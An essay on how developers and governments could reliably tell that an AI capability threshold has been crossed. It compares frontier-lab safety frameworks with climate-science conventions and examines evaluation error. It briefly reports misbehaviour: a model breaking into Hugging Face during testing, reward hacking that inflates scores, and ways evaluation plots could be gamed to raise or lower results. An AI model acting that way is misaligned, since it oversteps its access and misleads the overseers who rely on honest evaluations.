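# How institutions could reliably recognize that an AI capability threshold has been crossed

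## What a capability threshold is and what recognizing one involves

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a developer or government has specified in advance as requiring further safeguards. Thresholds apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, because nobody has yet seen what these models can do in wide use. The thresholds cover abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems.

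A capability threshold matters as part of an if-then commitment, a promise to take stated measures if a model crosses the threshold. Such a promise is attractive because people who disagree about how soon a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. But the usefulness of that agreement depends on how reliably someone can tell that a model has crossed the threshold.

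The main way to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold is an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do. It may be a written exam, a programming task with a checkable answer, or an experiment in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. The difference in how well the two groups do is the model's uplift. A commitment also needs a trigger, the evidence and decision rule that put the promised measures into effect. Because safeguards take time to build, a developer may add an early-warning threshold, a lower level that a model should reach some time before the dangerous one.

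### A commitment on biological weapons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's commitment on biological weapons is a good example to trace because it has since gone from a promise to working safeguards.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them, if the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold depends on uplift, or how much the model helps, so a model could know a great deal of biology and still fall short if that knowledge did not get an amateur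 much closer to a weapon.

The "then" is a package of protections that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its main component is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic adds access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief with the weights could remove the safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the biological commitment came due,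 still opened with a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

From October 2024, Anthropic's rule required safeguards if the company could not make an affirmative case that a model was still sufficiently far from the threshold, even if no test had shown that the model gave dangerous help. The company gave up on naming the decisive tests in advance because fixed tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and because its best tests kept changing.

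In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the relevant models as a precaution, and it has since judged the burden on the company reasonable. The commitment worked in the sense that the protections exist, but Anthropic acted without having established that the condition in its promise had been met.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced the third version of the policy in February 2026, it wrote that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come near a threshold, but the company remained substantially unsure whether they had passed it.

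In biology, for example, a model that fails a written virology exam is unlikely to be much use to an amateur weapon maker, so failure is decent evidence of low risk. Passing is far weaker evidence of high risk, because the amateur must still get hold of materials and do the bench work, and an exam measures neither. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it has lost its strong argument that the risk from a given model is low, without gaining a strong argument that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Slower and more realistic evidence, including a large laboratory trial, has not resolved the ambiguity.

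Anthropic had a stake in this account. The ambiguity was one of three reasons it gave for rewriting the policy, and the rewrite changed its most demanding safeguards from its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. A company that wants looser commitments has a motive for finding the old thresholds unworkable. But the same difficulty appears in other cases. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, and conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, using a different framework and assessing a different danger, announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. That is the same zone of ambiguity, so the problem looks general to the field, whatever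 use Anthropic made of it.

### The frameworks and laws at the end of 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and the policy page, updated on December 2, still lists it as current (Anthropic, 2026). The policy contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: the one for amateurs described above, and a higher one for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could, if misaligned, commit sabotage that later has catastrophic consequences. The fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to do alone.

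Every three to six months Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that discusses, among other things, whether it believes it has crossed any of these thresholds. Outside review of the report is mandatory in only two cases. One is a request from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in the company's governance. In the other, the report must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the automated-research threshold, and the public version must leave out a good deal that matters. That arrangement has an awkward consequence. Unless the trust steps in, the duty to let outsiders check Anthropic's judgment begins only once Anthropic has itself judged that the threshold is behind it. (It can invite reviewers earlier, and has.)

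OpenAI uses fewer levels. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two thresholds within each area. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorted its evaluations by the same three areas and two levels. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both models in that release rate Critical for cybersecurity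 and High for biology and chemistry, and the stronger one also rates High for self-improvement.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, has the most developed early-warning system. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without further protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to a closer examination and a response plan. The plan may be to add protections or, if Google decides the model is still far from the critical level, to move the alert threshold.

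These companies set different thresholds. Anthropic's first biological threshold depends on who receives the help. Google's critical level depends on how much expected harm the help adds, for actors with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could cross one and not the other, so the claim that a model "has crossed the biological weapons threshold" is meaningless unless it is clear which company's threshold is meant.

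Governments have begun to write this practice into law. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act all call on frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. GovAI regards the companies' voluntary policies as a foundation for all three. The European code is less binding than the two American statutes, since companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. All three leave developers largely free to choose where a threshold lies and what counts as crossing it.

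### How recognition fails

A false alarm is a declared crossing that has not happened. The events around Astra suggest how disruptive one could be. OpenAI had found that the model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and a different unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI responded by pausing about two weeks of training, putting its largest run on hold, and requiring a form of monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing bill. The alarm about Astra proved correct. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared it the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. If the tests had shown otherwise, much of the disruption and expense would have been for a danger that did not exist, and people would have taken the next alarm less seriously.

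The opposite error is a miss, a crossing that nobody declares. The Hugging Face break-in came close to being one. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model responsible because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Another possible miss, at Anthropic, is in dispute. METR, an independent evaluator with access to confidential data, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This doesn't show that they had, but it does mean that two parties with much of the same evidence could not agree on whether the threshold had been crossed.

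A correct finding can also arrive too late to be useful. Anthropic reports that its more thorough biological studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Even accurate results for the older model may then tell evaluators little about the newer ones.

A finding can be correct and timely and still persuade nobody. This matters because Anthropic had planned, on reaching a threshold, to show its evidence to governments and competitors and press them to act too. That mostly did not happen. Anthropic could protect its own models when it only suspected that they had crossed a threshold, but suspicion was a weak argument for asking everyone else to accept the same burdens. People are also harder to persuade when announcements seem to conflict. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which found, with some uncertainty,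 that the model did not meet the threshold for AI-accelerated research. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. A reader who saw only one of them would have been misled.

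### A comparison, and the steps involved

Climate scientists have worked for decades on a similar problem. Global temperature goes up and down from year to year without any outside push, so their record is noisy. The cause of the warming was long in dispute, because the sun and volcanoes, as well as greenhouse gases, affect temperature. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Action is expensive, so the people who would pay for it have reason to contest the finding. AI has a version of each difficulty. Test scores fluctuate, faster progress may come from more chips and staff instead of from AI doing the research, and safeguards cost money. But AI has no simple instrument like the thermometer, with a unit everybody accepts, and no record a century and a half long. A method that works for the climate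 may therefore fail for AI, so each method needs checking separately.

Recognizing a crossing takes several steps. Someone has to define the threshold precisely enough that a crossing could be dated. Institutions then have to measure what the model can do, which includes elicitation, the effort to draw out all of a model's capabilities so that a poor test is not mistaken for a weak model. They next have to detect a change in the measurements, which, as climate scientists use the term, means showing that the change is larger than ordinary fluctuation would plausibly produce. Attribution then estimates how much of the change each possible cause accounts for. Some thresholds depend on this directly. For example, the criterion in Anthropic's test for accelerated research is whether it is plausible that a doubled rate of progress owes much to automation. Where measurement is insufficient, institutions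 pool the judgment of experts. They have to report the result with a stated degree of confidence, in words that readers will understand as the writer intended. They also have to keep the definition fixed throughout, although the people responsible for it may learn good reasons to change it just as a model approaches the threshold. Finally, someone has to decide whether to act, probably on incomplete evidence.

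## Defining a threshold so that a crossing can be dated

Two careful people can look at the same evidence and date a crossing six months apart because they have different ideas of what counts as one. A definition prevents this if it settles what quantity to measure, what baseline to compare it with, how long a period to average over, and whose data to use. The date of crossing the 1.5°C limit on global warming, for example, depends heavily on all four choices, even though the number looks exact.

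### The 1.5°C limit

The Paris Agreement doesn't specify which years count as pre-industrial, how to average the temperature, or which temperature record to use. Scientists mostly follow the conventions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Approaching 1.5°C* (Betts, Belcher and colleagues, 2023) explains that the IPCC uses the 1850–1900 average to represent pre-industrial conditions. Factories were already burning coal by then, but earlier thermometer records cover too little of the globe.

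The IPCC dates the crossing of a warming level to the middle of the 20-year period whose average reaches it. The period is long because El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, can push a single year well above the trend, and a large volcanic eruption can pull one well below it. The year 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above the baseline, but it did not count as a crossing under the IPCC's rule.

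This stability comes with a delay. If confirming a crossing requires all 20 years of data, confirmation comes ten years after the crossing. Betts and colleagues calculate that the world passed 1.0°C in 2011, which nobody could have confirmed from observations until 2021. A ten-year average would have halved the wait, dating the crossing to 2012 and allowing confirmation in 2017. Backward-looking averages also understate how warm the world is now. For 2022, the average of the previous 20 years was 1.03°C and the average of the previous ten was 1.15°C, while methods that estimate the current level directly gave about 1.24°C.

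One of those direct methods fits a straight line to the last 30 years and takes its end point. Another draws a smooth curve through the record, although the answer for 2022 ranged from 1.08 to 1.34°C depending on the settings. A third calculates how much warming human activity has caused. Betts and colleagues reject all three for this purpose, mainly because the IPCC's projections use 20-year averages. If scientists forecast the crossing with one definition and announced it with another, it could seem to come early or late for no physical reason, and people might then lose confidence in the forecasts. Betts and colleagues also object to using human-caused warming because the damage depends on the actual temperature, whatever its cause.

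They propose keeping the 20-year average but centering it on the present, by joining the last ten years of observations to a projection of the next ten. This gives about 1.26°C for 2022. Part of that figure is a forecast, but over ten years the choice of emissions scenario hardly matters. With the same British climate projections, three scenarios ranging from rapid cuts to fairly high emissions gave 1.23, 1.24 and 1.25°C. The choice of forecaster mattered more, since a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) forecast gave 1.31°C.

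The method also dates past crossings reasonably well. With the WMO forecast, it dates the 1.0°C crossing to 2011, the same year as the full 20-year average, and with the British projections, to 2014. For 0.5°C, it gives 1988 instead of 1985. An error of up to three years seems worth accepting to avoid a ten-year wait.

A single hot year is still useful as a warning, because it is evidence about the long-term average even though it doesn't prove that the limit has been broken. Bevacqua and colleagues (2025), in *A year above 1.5 °C signals ...*, found that unless countries cut emissions very sharply, the first year above 1.5°C falls inside the first 20-year period that averages 1.5°C. The official crossing date is the midpoint of that period, so if 2024 was the first such year, the crossing would fall within about ten years of 2024, before or after. Cannon (2025), in *Twelve months at 1.5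 °C signals earlier than expected breach of Paris Agreement threshold*, studied the run of twelve months at or above 1.5°C that ended in June 2024. He found that in climate simulations, the long-term average has usually crossed 1.5°C before such a run occurs. That conclusion is stronger, but it depends on the simulations producing hot spells about as often as the real climate does.

*State of the Global Climate 2024* (WMO, 2025) put long-term warming in 2024 at between 1.34 and 1.41°C, depending on the method. Governments have accepted the IPCC reports that contain the 20-year averaging convention, but they have not formally adopted any definition of when the world reaches 1.5°C. So even here, the averaging rule is a custom among scientists that a government could dispute.

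### The thresholds for AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. These thresholds need to be defined at least as carefully as the 1.5°C threshold for global warming, because each depends on comparing the current speed of progress with an earlier or hypothetical speed.

Anthropic's current text offers two ways to meet its threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that the company "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". This acceleration must also be plausibly linked to automation and seem likely to increase further if the trend continues.

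"Double" the rate of progress has to be defined carefully, because AI progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit through better algorithms. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold. A reader who took "double" to mean 18-fold would announce a crossing when progress had sped up by only about a third.

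The current rate of progress must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic settled on this baseline in July 2026 after discussing a hypothetical case in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate, but AI tools kept it at the old rate. AI would then have doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, since it gives little reason to expect a runaway process.

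That seems right, but it leaves a baseline that is hard to check. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, only Anthropic can observe its own fastest past rate, and the definition gives no number for either. The company's 2025 policy had a more specific baseline, which an outsider could at least have tried to check. It measured progress by the growth in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the world's most capable model, and its baseline was the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic put that at roughly 35-fold a year, so doubling the rate, which fits two years of growth into one, meant about 1,000-fold a year.

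When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept the old period but described the test as whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out, and Anthropic acknowledged, that this could mean doubling either the rate of aggregate progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, settled on aggregate progress.

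The two readings are far apart. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Researchers mainly improve algorithms, which are only one of the two factors in effective compute. If the supply of chips keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve at well over twice their old rate to double the overall rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power still grows 3-fold in a year, so for effective compute to grow 81-fold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would ordinarily take three years.

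Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, so speeding up their work does not speed up discoveries by the same amount. Under Cotra's simple assumption that labor and experiments matter about equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times (3 × 3) as much research labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it AI caused, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes 4 to 9 times as much research labor. The figure rises over time because researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner.

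Under the same assumptions, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithmic progress would speed up by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.4. A 9-fold year would become roughly a 14-fold year, making overall progress only about 20% faster. A company could therefore pass the productivity version of the threshold while remaining far from the aggregate-progress version. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold from internal models. If those reports are even roughly right, the productivity version was passed long ago, and only the aggregate-progress version remains in question. The square-root rule is a crude model and the true gap may be larger or smaller, but the two versions would agree only under very different assumptions.

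OpenAI uses something like both readings, at different levels. Under its Preparedness Framework Version 2, a model is High in self-improvement if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, relative to the researchers' 2024 baseline. The Critical level concerns the pace of progress. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining this for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. The fixed year makes the baseline clear, but the unit of progress is less clear because OpenAI decides what counts as a generation and, under pressure, could make its generations larger or smaller.

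Google's threshold is the vaguest. A model reaches Google's acceleration level if the company has used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google doesn't specify which years the historical rates cover or how large an increase counts as "substantially". Besides testing the model, it may use evidence of its own success in speeding up research. It reasons that nobody else is likely to put much more effort into such research, so its own experience is a fair guide to what the model can do. This is reasonable, but outsiders cannot see the evidence.

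| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Averaging rule | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, by IPCC convention | Global average surface temperature | 1850–1900 | 20 years, dated to the midpoint | Published temperature records |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Rate of aggregate AI progress, doubled | Rate expected without AI help, and fastest past rate without it | A year's progress, observed or expected | None named |
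| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Time per model generation, cut to a fifth | 2024 | "Several months" | None named |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Rate of AI progress, "substantially" faster | "Historical rates" | None | Tests and Google's own research experience |

The last column is the one that worries me least in the climate case and matters most in the other three.

Anyone can download the temperature records and repeat the calculation, but a reader who wants to know when an AI system crossed a capability threshold has to rely on the company's own account.

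### What to measure

An outside index could help define a threshold. The usual test of a model is a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, but a benchmark stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%. To avoid this problem, the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which lets people compare models released years apart.

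The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, plus a slope a for how sharply scores rise as models reach that difficulty. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They find the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if enough other models link their tests. Ho and colleagues show that the resulting series can reveal a rapid acceleration.

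Two models fix the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. According to the forum post *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, at 150. It is meaningless to call a model that scores 160 twice as capable as one that scores 80. An acceleration threshold instead compares rates, such as twice as many points per year, and this comparison is meaningful only if a ten-point gain represents about the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The post gives a reason to doubt that it does. Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which suggests that ability has more than one dimension, so the post tries four.

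Epoch AI periodically updates the data behind the index, and a new fit can shift old scores, so a definition would also have to specify which release counts. Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to an outside summary titled *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable to the public ones. The main published measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from this private version, so outsiders cannot reproduce that measurement.

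METR's own measure, the time horizon, has a more natural unit. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve for each model that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. A 50% horizon of eight hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours, not that it can work alone for that long. The horizon for 80% reliability would be much shorter.

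Time horizons show why the baseline matters. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The acceleration factor (the current rate of progress divided by the baseline rate) is therefore 1.9, close to a doubling. But the trend may have sped up in 2024, and a baseline starting then would give a smaller factor. METR has also changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough either way.

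The measured date of a crossing also depends on the choice of tasks and curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that an earlier set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the usual curve tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one. The uncertainty was often a factor of two in each direction, or 3.6 months of progress at the current pace. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that then mattered most. Many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which developers were training their models on anyway. A company could therefore inflate its score without cheating, and one that wanted to stay under a legal limit could presumably lower it.

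The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different quantity as the yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. To calculate it, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, reverses the sign and takes the exponential.

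Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, and a developer can track it during training. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. This can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at its perplexity limit could keep building more capable models without ever crossing it. Kaplan works for a competitor, but Anthropic published its own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, and the objection is strong regardless of who makes it. Perplexity might work as one of several measures, but it would be too easy to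 avoid as the only trigger.

### What averaging costs when progress is fast

Even with a perfect quantity to measure, confirming a crossing would take time, and this delay is a much worse problem for AI than for the climate. Suppose a government sets a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, and adapts the IPCC's rule by dating the crossing to the middle of the first 12-month period whose average reaches 40 hours. Confirmation then arrives six months after the crossing. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 6 / 3.6 = 1.67 times during those six months, which multiplies it by 2^1.67, or about 3.2. Models can therefore already handle more than three weeks' work when the government confirms that they have reached the one-week threshold.

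(The government would have to average the logarithm of the horizon. A plain average gives too much weight to the later, larger values, and would date the crossing about a month too early.)

The IPCC's ten-year wait is far longer, but the climate changes slowly. In 2021, when the 20-year average could first confirm 1.0°C, most direct estimates put warming at around 1.2°C, an overshoot of about 20%. The AI overshoot in the example is more than 200%. A three-month average would reduce that overshoot to about 33%, but it would rely on the few models released in those three months.

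Betts and colleagues' remedy works well here too. The government could combine six months of observations with a six-month projection. Suppose its forecasters assume the old doubling time of seven months when the true one is 3.6. Their estimate of the current horizon would be about 13% too low, and they would recognize the crossing about three weeks late instead of six months late. The error is limited because half the window is real data and the forecast covers only a short period.

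This approach works less well for the AI research thresholds, because the quantity being measured is the rate of progress itself. If that rate suddenly doubled, a measure of the past year's progress would take a full year to show the whole doubling, and in Anthropic's example the company would by then have gone through an 81-fold scaleup. Using a forecast for part of the year would save time, but the forecasters would have to assume how fast progress will be, which is what is in dispute. They would have to base that assumption mostly on recent trends and a company's plans, whereas climate forecasters can rely on well-tested physics.

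Anthropic has experienced this delay. Zinner compares successive versions of its filing to investors. In the version of October 26, 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and a week later it added that this had already happened. The words "observe or expect" in its threshold are a reasonable response because they let the company act on a forecast, as it did in November. But the definition does not specify how far ahead the company may forecast or what method it must use, and Zinner notes that Anthropic kept forecasts for future models, among other material, out of METR's public assessment. Betts and colleagues named the forecasts they used, so anyone who doubts their figure can recalculate it with a different one. If an expectation can count as a crossing, the developer also needs to publish the forecast behind it so that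 people outside the company can check the date.

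## Why capability evaluations give uncertain answers

A good definition settles what would count as a crossing, but evaluators still have to measure the model, and their measurements contain errors. Random errors make a model look too strong about as often as too weak, and more testing reduces them. Other errors push the result in the same direction however often evaluators repeat the test. Such a test can still be useful if the direction of the error is known. For example, a model that fails a test that makes models look stronger than they are is probably weak.

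### Sampling error

A test score contains random error because the tasks are a sample from a much larger set that the evaluators could have chosen, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a model that scores 50% on 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 percentage points, so the interval is about ±14 points, from 36% to 64%. Halving the error requires four times as many tasks, so narrowing the interval to ±3 points takes 1,067 tasks.

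Suppose a developer concludes that a model has crossed a capability threshold if it scores at least 50% on a test. With 50 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 45% would falsely pass more than a quarter of the time, and one whose true rate is 55% would fall short about a fifth of the time. With 1,000 tasks, each error would happen less than once in a thousand tests.

The formula assumes the tasks are unrelated. But if ten questions concern the same virus, a model with little information about it may get all ten wrong, so these questions provide less evidence than ten on different subjects. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies a standard correction from the statistics of experiments, calculating the error from groups of related questions instead of treating each question as separate evidence.

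The same correction matters when evaluators run each task several times. METR gives a model six independent runs at every task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a hypothetical test of 50 tasks with the same split, where runs of the mixed tasks succeed half the time, six runs of each task make 300 attempts. The simple formula gives an interval of ±6 points for 300 attempts. But two runs of the same task usually agree (their correlation is 2/3), so the 300 attempts provide only as much information as 300 / (1 + 5 × 2/3), or about 69, uncorrelated ones. The correct interval is therefore about ±12 points, only two points better than the interval from a single run of the 50 tasks.

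### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

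That example is old, and the gap may be smaller for today's models. Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might need less scaffolding because developers would train them to work as agents. But an evaluator cannot directly check how large the remaining gap is.

METR's procedure shows what careful elicitation involves. Its staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger set, because adjusting the scaffold to the tasks used for scoring would inflate the score. They also check whether the model was allowed to use enough text. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

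Models sometimes get a task marked as solved without doing it, which is called reward hacking. METR searches for this both automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs before changing any scores. Without these checks, reward hacking could inflate a model's score while weak elicitation lowered it, and nobody could tell from the score which error was larger.

### Saturated tests and the limits of time horizons

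A test is saturated once the best models solve nearly all of it. A much better model would then score about the same as a good one.

METR had this problem early in 2026, when it estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that it expected to take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The upper end of the interval is more than five times the estimate because too few tasks were hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the interval covers about 13 months of progress. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

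The curve that METR fits to the results can also mislead. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured when it introduced time horizons in March 2025. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled down the whole curve. The curve made this model look weaker, but it tends to raise the 50% horizons of more recent models.

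In November 2026 METR published results from a harder set of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. METR rates each task by how long it takes a person, which is harder to measure for longer tasks. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work, and new models would arrive before they finished. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are therefore estimates.

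*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's chart to estimate how much errors in the human completion times affect the time horizons. METR's method treats each time as exact, but allowing for ordinary uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If the human times were all too long, or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. METR thinks its times are probably too long because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. That would make models look more capable than they are. However, METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%.

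If the factor of 2.3 also applied to the November results, a model with a measured horizon of 27 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A government with a threshold at 40 hours would not know whether the model had crossed it, and its date for the crossing could be wrong by more than four months. A threshold for the rate of progress would be much less affected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out when evaluators compare one model with the next. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The main remaining worry is that METR may have used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which would make the experts' times on those tasks too short and recent progress look slower than it was.

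Even a reliable estimate of how fast AI time horizons double doesn't show how much capability each doubling adds. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons could rise sharply as models moved through the two-to-30-minute range, even if underlying progress was steady.

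Evaluators can usually tell which of two AI models is more capable, but they have much more trouble telling by how much. Epoch AI's index may have this weakness, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that every measure of AI capability does. For the thresholds on accelerated AI research, this weakness is a bigger problem than the width of METR's confidence intervals.

### Tests that differ from the dangerous task

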